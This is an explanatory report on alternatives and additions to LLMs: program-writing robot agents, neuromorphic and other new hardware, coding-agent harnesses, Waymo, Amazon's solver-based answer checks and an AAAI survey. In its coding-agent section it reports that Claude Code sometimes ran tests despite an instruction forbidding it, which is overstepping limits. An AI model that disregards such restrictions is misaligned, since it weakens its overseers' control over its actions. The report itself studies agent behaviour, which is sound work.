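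Language models control robots better when they can write programs that call the robot's skills. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, gave GPT-6 Astra a library of functions for moving the arm, locating objects and picking things up with a VLA. Usually, an LLM calls one function, receives the result and camera images, and then decides what to do next. GPT-6 Astra could instead write a short Python program that combined several calls, checked the results and tried again after a failure. In one episode, a single program calculated how high to hold a bowl, lowered it and let go, replacing four calls to the LLM.

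Across 700 simulated tasks, writing programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%, with the same model and skills. For tasks that both versions solved, it cut input tokens by 65% and the cost per task from $1.63 to $0.74. The programs also let the agent improvise a little. After dropping a coffee pot, it used the angle of the lid to work out how to turn the pot upright, and then set it on the stove. Long kitchen tasks remained difficult, with a success rate of 39.4%. Both versions could also check whether the simulator had marked the task as finished, a signal that a real kitchen doesn't provide.

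In another test, Si and colleagues removed the VLA and that signal. GPT-6 Astra, using a small set of geometric functions and ordinary camera images, scored 51.6% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark designed for pretrained robot policies. It scored less than half as much when it steered the gripper directly. The best previous entry on the public leaderboard had scored 32.2%. The researchers wrote the geometric functions, so people supplied part of the skill. Simulations also reproduce friction and slipping only roughly.

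The result still counts against the view that robots need a new kind of model, because a general LLM with a few hand-written functions beat networks trained specifically to control robots. Its method was partly symbolic, since the plan was a program, but the LLM wrote the program itself, as with the ARC puzzles. Smaller models can also learn to write such programs. Si and colleagues used RL on just 45 tasks to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on tasks it had never seen from 18.8% to 44.1%.

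### A trial on car production lines

The trial closest to ordinary work took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into the matching containers. Gemini Robotics ER, a reasoning model, tracked the whole process, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%.

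DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% figure covered, how long they took or whether the robot kept pace with the line, as 凤凰网 points out. What counted as one task also matters. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and a container takes ten, only about 66% of containers would be right at the first attempt. If it is the rate for a full container, the robot is much closer to being useful, though a factory would still have to catch one faulty container in 25.

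*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of further training had markedly improved the model and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. A few weeks is quick by the standards of industrial automation, but the robot still needed training for this particular job. V-JEPA 2-AC worked in new laboratories without such training, though on much simpler tasks and far less reliably.

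## Measured speed and energy of neuromorphic and other new hardware

RoboJEPA needed many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and several seconds to plan a movement. That is far more computing than a battery-powered robot could carry. Data centres' electricity use is also projected to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, according to an International Energy Agency projection cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Several research groups therefore want to replace the GPU. Some aim only to make existing models cheaper to run. Others expect new chips to make different and better algorithms practical, a much bigger claim with far less evidence.

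### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A processor writing text for one user has to fetch all the model's weights from memory for every token, and it uses each weight once per fetch. Reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to Patel and Singh, while an arithmetic operation on the processor takes only a few. These figures come from an older generation of chips, but the gap has persisted.

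The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fill 16 gigabytes. Each token therefore requires two billion 64-bit reads, which use 2.6 to 5.2 joules. The eight billion multiplications and additions use about 0.04 joules, at 5 picojoules each. On these figures, moving the weights takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as computing with them.

Cloud companies share each reading of the weights among many users, but they must also read each conversation's stored keys and values separately. For Llama 3 8B, the keys and values for a text of 128,000 tokens would take up 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights.

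Engineers usually compare systems in joules per token. A watt is one joule per second, so

$$\text{joules per token}=\frac{\text{watts}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a language model on 16 cards that together drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second (*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, 2024). Dividing power by speed gives 0.024 joules per token, or about 150 million tokens per kilowatt-hour. The 672 watts cover only the cards, not the server's two ordinary processors. Researchers differ in which components they count, which makes their results hard to compare.

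### Spikes, events and memory beside computation

A neuron in an ordinary artificial network outputs a number every time the network runs. Neurons in the brain are silent most of the time and send a brief pulse, called a spike, once they have received enough input. A common simplified version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running total *U* that leaks away over time:

$$U_t=\beta\,U_{t-1}+I_t$$

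*I* is the new input, and β is a number below 1 that sets how fast the total, *U*, leaks. When *U* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *U* resets. With β at 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4, *U* goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron fires on the third step.

A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron only has to add a weight, with no multiplication. The chip saves more work through **event-driven computation**, in which it skips neurons that haven't spiked and doesn't fetch their weights. If 80% of a layer's inputs are zero, the chip needs to read only a fifth of the layer's weights. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that GPUs gain much less from scattered zeros, because GPU threads work in lockstep and GPU memory is fastest when it delivers long unbroken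 blocks.

Neuromorphic chips also put memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each of which stores its own weights and neuron states. The cores exchange messages only when there is something to send. A message can carry a whole number, so the chip can also run networks that don't use plain spikes. The messages share a grid of links, which can get congested. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026) found in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* that with a simple rectangular arrangement of cores, the running time can grow faster than the size of the network layer, though other arrangements avoid this.

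Hala Point, which Intel first installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, joins 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a system with 1.15 billion neurons. Intel reported that the system performed more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. That figure is high, but it counts only arithmetic, which uses a small share of the energy needed to run an LLM.

IBM's NorthPole chip places memory beside its computing circuits but does not use spikes. Its 256 cores hold a total of 192 megabytes of memory, which they can read at 13 terabytes a second. The chip runs trained networks but does not train them.

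### NorthPole against GPUs

Appuswamy and colleagues' model had 3 billion parameters in 14 transformer layers. Each layer occupied one card, the output layer took two more, and the weights stayed on the chips. The system served 28 users at once, and each user got a new token about every millisecond.

The researchers compared NorthPole with four kinds of GPU running the same model. An H100 serving a single user took 2.5 milliseconds per token and used 73 times as much energy per token as NorthPole. IBM's headline figure comes from this comparison, which favors NorthPole because a large GPU leaves most of its capacity unused when it serves one user. An L4, a small and efficient GPU, served 64 users with only 2.2 times as much energy per token as NorthPole. Each user waited 46 milliseconds per token, but the resulting 22 tokens a second is still faster than most people read. NorthPole's main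 strength is that it is both fast and efficient, which would help an agent that has to write a long chain of reasoning before it acts.

Even the 2.2 figure is uncertain. Appuswamy and colleagues measured NorthPole's power but could not measure how the GPUs' power changed with the number of users, so they assigned each GPU a fixed power value. This may have made the GPUs look worse. NorthPole also did most of its calculations with 4-bit numbers, whereas the GPUs stored weights in 4 bits but calculated with 16-bit numbers.

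On-chip memory also limits the size of the model. At 4 bits each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill about 2,600 NorthPole chips, not counting the memory needed for keys and values.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Standard transformers are a poor fit for Loihi 2, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues changed the model in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024). They restricted nearly all the weights to −1, 0 or +1, which turns multiplication into adding, subtracting or skipping. They also replaced attention with a running state of fixed size, as linear-attention models do. They trained versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest version of SpikeGPT, an earlier spiking model from the same group, had about 216 million, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New Preprint* (2024).

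The changes slightly reduced quality. Zhu and colleagues' largest model averaged 49.9% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. They project that their design would overtake the transformer at about 10²³ training operations. Their largest run used roughly a sixtieth of that, so the projection is a long extrapolation.

For Loihi 2 they used a version with 370 million parameters and reported at least four times the throughput and a tenth of the energy of transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices. They measured a single chip and derived the figure for the complete system by allowing for a 20% slowdown from communication between chips. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, had arrived at a much smaller advantage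 for the same model, about three times the throughput and half the energy. Richter and colleagues then projected what would happen if more of the model's activations were zero. These are the figures for generating text at a sequence length of 500 tokens:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Implied watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million, Loihi 2, derived from one chip | 59.4 | 0.071 | 4.2 |
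| 370 million, Loihi 2, preliminary 32-chip estimate | 41.5 | 0.405 | 16.8 |
| 370 million with more zeros, Loihi 2, projected | 224.1 | 0.075 | 16.8 |
| Alireo, 400 million, Jetson | 14.3 | 0.723 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2, 500 million, Jetson | 13.4 | 0.791 | 10.6 |

The last column, which is the product of the other two, shows that the two estimates for the original model differ mainly in power. The model occupies 24 chips, one for each block of layers. Only one chip computes at a time while the model writes, and Zhu and colleagues' estimate implies that the whole system draws 4.2 watts, the same as a single chip. The other 23 chips probably draw some power while idle. Until somebody measures a complete system at the plug, the saving could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

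The comparison with the Jetson has other problems. The transformers on it used 16-bit weights, although 4-bit versions are common and need much less memory traffic. Richter and colleagues note that the Loihi 2 version left out the final layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each token. A user who chose the Loihi 2 system for the saving would also get a much weaker model. Abreu and colleagues report an average benchmark score of 39.6% for the model adapted to Loihi and 51.1% for Qwen2, on tests where guessing would score about 33%. Qwen2 had far more training, so the gap doesn't show that the adapted design is bad.

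Abreu and colleagues also tested an H100, on which a transformer with 370 million parameters produced only about 22 tokens a second. In IBM's experiment, an H100 produced 406 a second from a model eight times as large. Slow software must have slowed the first H100, and it may have slowed the Jetson too. The H100 was still efficient at processing input, because a GPU can process many tokens of a prompt together. On an input of 8,000 tokens, it used 1.4 millijoules per token to run the adapted model, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

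### Models with more silence

Richter and colleagues' method sets every near-zero activation to exactly zero. The network learns a separate cut-off for each group of weights, and a penalty during training encourages more zeros. In the model with 370 million parameters, this removed up to 76% of the multiply-and-add operations, while average benchmark accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. A less aggressive setting removed 64% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A version with 2.7 billion parameters lost 2.1 points.

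They projected the performance of these models on Loihi 2 without running them on it. They started from Abreu and colleagues' figure of 41.5 tokens a second and assumed that time is proportional to the remaining work. With 20% of the operations left, throughput rises fivefold, and lighter traffic between chips adds another 7%, which gives the projected 224 tokens a second. The projections depend heavily on the starting figure. The sparse model's projected energy, 0.075 joules per token, is slightly higher than Zhu and colleagues' estimate for the original model without the extra zeros.

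The largest gains in the abstract, 37 times the throughput and a sixteenth of the energy of a transformer on an edge GPU, are projections for reading a 500-token prompt. The GPU, a Jetson, is much more efficient on longer prompts, so at 8,000 tokens the projections are six times the throughput and a quarter of the energy.

Another approach is to convert an existing LLM into a spiking one. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, did this with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They round each activation to a whole number and send it as a series of spikes. Using both positive and negative spikes halves the number of time steps. They report a sevenfold energy reduction compared with an earlier spiking LLM, and up to thirteenfold compared with a 4-bit version of the original model. They present the model as an inspiration for future chips, so these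 figures are best treated as estimates of what such a chip might save.

A spiking neural network saves energy only if it uses few enough spikes. Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash (2025) assume in *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* that a multiplication with an addition uses 4.6 picojoules and an addition alone uses 0.9. A spiking network replaces each multiplication with one addition per spike, so it breaks even at about five spikes. If a value takes 16 time steps and the neuron fires in 20% of them, the average is 3.2 spikes and the arithmetic uses 37% less energy. With 64 time steps at the same rate, it uses 2.5 times as much energy as the multiplication it replaces. This calculation leaves out memory traffic, which usually uses more energy than the arithmetic.

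Balaji and colleagues converted three sizes of GPT-2 and fine-tuned the spiking attention. They measured the loss of quality in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Parameters | Original perplexity | Spiking perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.1 | 21.8 | 27% |
| 345 million | 14.4 | 19.7 | 37% |
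| 763 million | 12.7 | 18.1 | 43% |

They concluded that the loss becomes unacceptable above about 300 million parameters. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this limit applies to one conversion method, not to spiking networks in general.

The energy results in Balaji and colleagues' paper are contradictory. The text gives a reduction of 65% to 85% for the attention step, estimated by counting operations, but a table lists higher energy for the spiking version at all three model sizes. When they ran the models on Graphcore chips, which are not neuromorphic, the smallest spiking model drew at least twice as much power as the original.

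### SymbolicLight V2

The best-controlled energy comparison uses a small model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. *SymbolicLight V2* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with 194 million parameters that mixes spikes and whole-number events with ordinary continuous values. Liu ran the same trained weights on three versions of the circuit. The baseline fetched every weight. The second version fetched only the weights that non-zero inputs needed, and the third also stopped loading empty parts of the key-value store.

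Liu estimated from the card's average power and speed that the final version used 24% to 28% less energy per request than the baseline, depending on prompt length. For the shortest prompt, skipping zeros accounted for about 19 percentage points of the saving. The rest came from the change to the key-value store, which would help an ordinary transformer too.

Skipping zeros saved only 19% of the energy, although simulations had shown that it halved the weight data the chip had to read. The card drew 23.6 watts when idle and 28.5 while generating text, so idle power accounted for 83% of the energy per token. Most of the saving came from finishing sooner. A chip designed for the purpose might idle at a much lower power, but the result shows that estimates based only on operation counts can overstate energy savings.

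Liu also reports that the FPGA used 89% less energy than an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU, to generate text after a short prompt, though the GPU used 32-bit numbers and the FPGA mostly 8-bit ones. For complete requests, the GPU used 7.4 times as much energy as the FPGA with 32-token prompts and 2.8 times as much with 256-token prompts. On a small ARM computer board, SmolLM2, an ordinary transformer with 135 million parameters, used less energy than SymbolicLight V2 at every prompt length.

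The model is also worse at predicting text. Its perplexity was 14.7, compared with 12.5 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. On four-choice questions about arithmetic and simple programs, it scored 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Liu reports that the model failed the quality criteria set in advance.

### Analog, optical and thermodynamic computing

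Digital chips represent numbers as patterns of ones and zeros. Other designs represent a number as a physical quantity and use the physics of the hardware to calculate with it.

**Analog in-memory computing** stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage represents the input, and the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet on one wire add up. For example, if one cell has a conductance of 3 microsiemens and an input of 0.2 volts, and another has 5 microsiemens and 0.1 volts, the total current is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps. A grid of cells can calculate all of a layer's weighted sums at once, right where the weights are stored. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips, with accuracy close to that of the digital version. The chip reached up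 to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Conductances vary from cell to cell and drift over time, and converting between currents and digital numbers offsets part of the energy saving.

**Optical computing** represents an input as the brightness of a beam of light. The weight sets what fraction of the light passes through an element in the beam's path, so a brightness of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 give 0.3. A detector then adds up the light from many beams. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and an Atari-playing agent at close to normal accuracy, which showed that optical chips can run real networks. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Lightmatter had not yet shown that optical chips save energy, since NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 imply about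 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per watt.

**Thermodynamic computing** uses random noise, which other computers spend energy suppressing. Noise makes the voltages in a set of connected circuits fluctuate. If a matrix *A* describes the connections, the covariances of the voltages, which measure how they vary together, settle at the inverse matrix *A*⁻¹. With a single circuit and *A* = 4, for example, the variance is 1/4. Recording the voltages and computing their covariances therefore inverts the matrix. Normal Computing did this with eight circuits on a board, in work published in 2025. An ordinary laptop can invert matrices with thousands of rows, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but no practical advantage. Another company, Extropic, estimated from simulations in 2025 that its chips could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU.

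### Quantum computers and living neurons

Quantum computers have shown a clear advantage for learning from quantum data. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 qubits of a Google processor to learn properties of physical systems from far fewer experiments than conventional methods need. Results on ordinary data are much less encouraging. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld simulated 12 popular quantum learning models on 160 small classification datasets and found that standard methods generally did better. Removing entanglement, which makes the models distinctively quantum, often did not worsen their performance.

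Living neurons have learned a few very simple tasks. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human and mouse brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the game Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed, and their rallies became longer within five minutes. In 2023 a team at Indiana University used a small clump of human brain tissue to help tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, and accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. Conventional software does both tasks better, but the Pong culture's quick improvement suggests that living neurons may need little experience to learn.

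### Cheaper models or better algorithms

There is a reasonably good case that new hardware can make existing kinds of models cheaper when they are small and serve one user at a time, as in a robot or a phone. The case is weaker for data centres, where a GPU can read the weights once to serve many users. Competition from better GPUs and software weakens it further. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 2.2-fold cost advantage lasts about seven months and a tenfold one about 20 months. A new chip keeps its lead only if it improves as quickly, though it can benefit from some of the same advances in algorithms.

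Lower precision reduces the memory traffic on conventional chips that new chips are meant to avoid. Methods cited by Patel and Singh compress weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, and recent GPUs support 8-bit arithmetic directly. Conventional chips are also adopting the most useful neuromorphic idea, which is to hold weights in fast on-chip memory. Cerebras and Groq, for example, sell processors that do this without spikes or any other imitation of the brain.

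None of these chips has changed how developers train language models. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on GPUs. IBM's team trained its model in 16-bit precision on a trillion tokens, then on another 8.5 billion to recover the accuracy lost in the move to 4 bits. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, which low-precision memory can't record. It also has to store intermediate results for the backward calculation, which takes up a lot of space.

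Software is a further obstacle. Timcheck and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of neuromorphic chips partly to their incompatible designs and partly to GPUs' heavily optimised software and large community of programmers. Patel and Singh report that GPUs still account for about 80% of revenue from AI chips, and conclude that neuromorphic and optical computing are not ready for production use with frontier models. On the maturity scale, most of this hardware has been shown in the laboratory, and NorthPole comes closest to winning a matched comparison.

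The bigger claim is that new hardware permits better algorithms, but the designs adapted to neuromorphic chips have so far been slightly or considerably less capable than transformers. Researchers do tend to pursue methods that run well on the chips they have, which Zhu and colleagues, borrowing an established phrase, call the "hardware lottery". In Liu's GPU experiment, for example, switching on SymbolicLight V2's extra events and its new attention method made the model 10% slower on an RTX 5090 and raised its energy use by 8%, so a researcher with only GPUs would have little reason to keep them. But the same changes also made the model worse at predicting text.

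Continual learning might be a better test of the claim. A chip that stores weights next to its computing circuits could in principle adjust them as it runs, without moving them to a separate processor. Intel hopes that Hala Point will lead to systems that learn continuously. The language models in these experiments all ran with frozen weights.

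## Combinations in routine use

Most of the new chips are still in the laboratory, but several other alternatives to LLMs already work inside commercial products, usually alongside other components. Coding agents combine an LLM with search programs, an interpreter and tests. Waymo's robotaxis combine several neural networks and train partly in a learned simulator.

### One bug in a coding agent

Suppose a test in an online shop's software expects 20% off a €50 order to leave €40, but the program returns €49.80 because it subtracts 0.2 instead of 20%. A programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the failing tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent might run the tests, read the error message, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again.

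The LLM chooses these steps but carries out none of them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The LLM's reply is either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the LLM again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

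| Part | Job in this example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Works out what is wrong, picks each step and writes the new line | Neural |
| Harness | Runs the requested tools and builds each prompt | Symbolic |
| Search program | Lists every line containing "discount" | Symbolic |
| Interpreter and tests | Run the code and compare 49.80 with 40 | Symbolic |
| Stored notes | Record, say, that this shop rounds to the nearest cent | Text, which the LLM has to interpret |
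| Permission check | Decides whether a command may run | Fixed rules or a trained classifier |

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code and Codex. All eleven find code with exact methods such as text search, not with embeddings, which are vectors that place passages of similar meaning close together. A search for "discount" therefore misses a file that calls it a "rebate", unless the LLM also searches for that word.

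These products use notes in place of continual learning. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty conversation, but the harness loads a file of instructions that people wrote and up to 200 lines of notes the LLM saved from earlier work. When a conversation grows too long, a summary replaces it, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost. Codex's summaries also include an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, so some of the agent's memory is not readable text.

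### Removing or adding one part at a time

Preventing coding agents from running code had little effect on how many bugs they fixed in one experiment, although running code looks like their most valuable symbolic step. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave Claude Code and Codex 200 real bugs, with and without permission to run the projects' code. Without permission, the share of bugs fixed was only 1.25 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens when it could not run the code.

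The ban was only an instruction, backed up by missing software, and Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway. When the researchers blocked the test commands on half of the bugs, it fixed 63 out of 100, compared with 67 when it could run anything. The sample is too small to rule out a real loss of several points. The bugs were also fairly easy, since the agents usually needed only one edit, and they came from public projects whose fixes may have been in the training data.

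In at least 81% of the failures, the agent's repair passed the checks that the agent had chosen to run but failed the official ones. An interpreter runs a test correctly, but running it doesn't show whether the test covers the right case. In the shop example, an agent that checked only an order of €1 would see the correct answer, €0.80, both before and after the repair.

More reasoning by the LLM can improve the tests. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, an agent that has to reason explicitly about the code at four stages of a repair. On a sample of harder bugs, it succeeded 53% of the time without any of the four reasoning steps and 68% with all of them. The biggest increase, from 61% to 68%, came from making the LLM work out inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. Every version of the agent could run tests,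 so the gain came from the LLM's reasoning.

Better tools and notes can help as well. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, kept GPT-5.4 fixed while another agent improved the harness over ten rounds, starting from a single tool for running commands. On 89 command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added the improved parts to the original harness one at a time:

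| Harness | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7 |
| With stored lessons only | 75.3 |
| With new tools only | 73.0 |
| With automatic checks between steps only | 71.9 |
| With new instructions only | 67.4 |
| With all four | 77.0 |

Twelve stored lessons alone produced most of the gain. However, the agent had tuned the harness on these same 89 tasks. On 500 bugs from another benchmark, the full version scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, and used 12% fewer tokens. It helped three weaker models more, raising their scores on the command-line tasks by 5 to 10 points.

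Extra code does not reliably help. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bugs with the same LLM. Later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as many tokens.

### Waymo's driver and its simulator

Waymo's driving model, as the company described it in December 2025, combines a vision-language model, a close relative of an LLM, with other components. One network quickly merges readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to identify what is around the car. The vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, is slower and interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Another network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, and a separate layer checks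 that the path is safe.

Waymo has long tested its driving software in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3 that generates matching camera and lidar readings. A simulation can start from a real recording and continue with generated scenes, such as a car approaching on the wrong side of the road. Because Genie learned from a wide range of videos, the simulator can also produce situations the fleet has rarely encountered. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions elephants and tornadoes. This is a commercial use of a learned world model, though Waymo has not published a measurement of how much the new simulator improves its driving.

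Waymo's safety record is much better documented. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo's safety page compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (a 95% reduction) and 357 fewer in which an airbag went off (an 82% reduction). These figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, and about 78 airbag crashes, compared with 435.

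With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance in that count alone. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers would cause only about three over this distance at the average US rate. An earlier Waymo analysis, accepted by a traffic-safety journal, covered 56.7 million miles and found large reductions for people outside cars too, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

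Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it has to report crashes to federal regulators, who could expose a serious undercount. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record doesn't show how they would perform on an unmapped country road. The record also doesn't show which part of the system is responsible for the results, because having sensors facing in every direction and no risk of a drunk driver would help with any kind of network.

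### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon sells a more explicitly symbolic combination, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025. An LLM first turns a company's policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a customer, an LLM translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

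Suppose an airline gives refunds only for cancellations at least 24 hours before departure, and its chatbot promises one to a customer who cancelled ten hours before. The translated answer contains two claims, that the customer gave ten hours' notice and that a refund is due, and the solver finds that together they contradict the policy. The solver can still give a wrong result if the translation is bad. Amazon advertises accuracy of "up to 99%", but a buyer can infer little from that figure about how well the product will work on their own documents. There is much less public evidence about the product's use than there is for Waymo or the coding agents.

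### Do coding agents vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Coding agents are neurosymbolic in the simple sense that they combine a neural network with explicit programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says Claude Code is that advance and makes the stronger claim that it is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. His evidence is the agent's source code, which leaked in 2026. He highlights a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, much of it one big set of if-then rules of the kind symbolic AI researchers used to write.

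That section is weak evidence for his claim. All conventional software consists of explicit instructions, and Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* presents the same 3,167 lines as an example of poor engineering. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness is only about 100 lines. Its developers report scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger, although with different models and at different times. If the ability came from the if-then rules, such a small harness should do far worse.

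The agents' reliance on tools is a better argument for Marcus's view. Even the 100-line agent works through a command line, and the agents that could not run tests could still search and edit files. Nobody has shown an LLM repairing a large program without such tools. AlphaProof, which he also cites, depended on a proof checker at every step. Symbols can also greatly reduce the data a system needs. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the researcher Jiayuan Mao says that a purely neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a picture relate to one another. Her system, which passes a neural network's output to a symbolic program, needs a tenth as many.

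Sutton takes the opposite view. He told *Nature*, which first published the article, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But a command line contains no hand-written theory of how to fix bugs. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon, argues that giving agents Python or a solver is compatible with the bitter lesson, because these tools don't encode how people think they think. The agent still has to discover how to use them.

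Claude Code fits Brooker's description well. People wrote the search program and the interpreter long before LLMs existed, and nobody wrote a rule for discounts. The LLM decided what to search for, what the error meant and which test to run. DeskCheck's results also fit the description, since it fixed more bugs with the same tools when the LLM reasoned more. Scientific American quotes another researcher, Brandon Colelough, who would regard a flexible "conductor" that coordinates neural and symbolic parts in any field as AGI. In coding agents, a general LLM already does a limited version of that job.

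Marcus is therefore right that the most successful LLM products are not pure LLMs, and people who expected a neural network alone to do everything were wrong. The evidence doesn't support his further claim that the progress came from the symbolic parts rather than from better models. It also doesn't settle whether agents will need the explicit knowledge and world models he wants to add next. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and says Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes.

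### What sales and mileage can't show

Deployment tests things that laboratories test badly, such as whether a system can handle months of unplanned events and whether people keep using it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents submitted in six months. This shows very wide use, but not how many of the changes were good. Waymo's mileage is stronger evidence because a crash is a clear failure and its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers.

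Neither record includes a matched comparison. No company has put a robotaxi with a different architecture on the same streets with the same sensors, data and budget. Failed products are also easy to overlook. Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Both companies combined learned networks with lidar and detailed maps, much as Waymo does, so judging this combination by Waymo alone would overstate how well it works.

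By December 2026, some alternatives had not yet matured into products. Nobody sold a general-purpose assistant that had learned without human text, planned with a JEPA world model or kept updating its own weights for each customer. Neither Ineffable Intelligence nor LeCun's AMI Labs had a product. Generated worlds did have customers, who used them for entertainment and to train other systems. The humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz trial did a single factory job. Waymo's driver is the most capable system in daily use that learned from experience, and it is limited to driving.

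## Expert surveys, forecasts and investment

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have no products to judge, so the case for them rests partly on what informed people expect. Surveys and forecasts record what they expect, and investments show how much money people will risk on those expectations.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics of LLMs often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The association received answers from 475 people and published the results in March 2025. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

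Some news reports changed the survey question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also left scaling out of its headline. The original question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, but asked only about scaling them up. A researcher who expected an LLM with continual learning to become AGI could therefore still have answered "very unlikely", since continual learning would be an addition to current approaches.

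The 76% is therefore evidence of doubt that larger versions of early-2025 systems would be enough, but it doesn't show that most researchers want to replace LLMs. Genewein and colleagues report similar doubt about the current recipe, yet they consider continual learning an evolution of it.

The sample also has limits. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Academics have less to gain from optimism about LLMs than company staff do, but they also see fewer unpublished results. About a fifth of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and AAAI warns that this self-selection may have biased the answers. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots.

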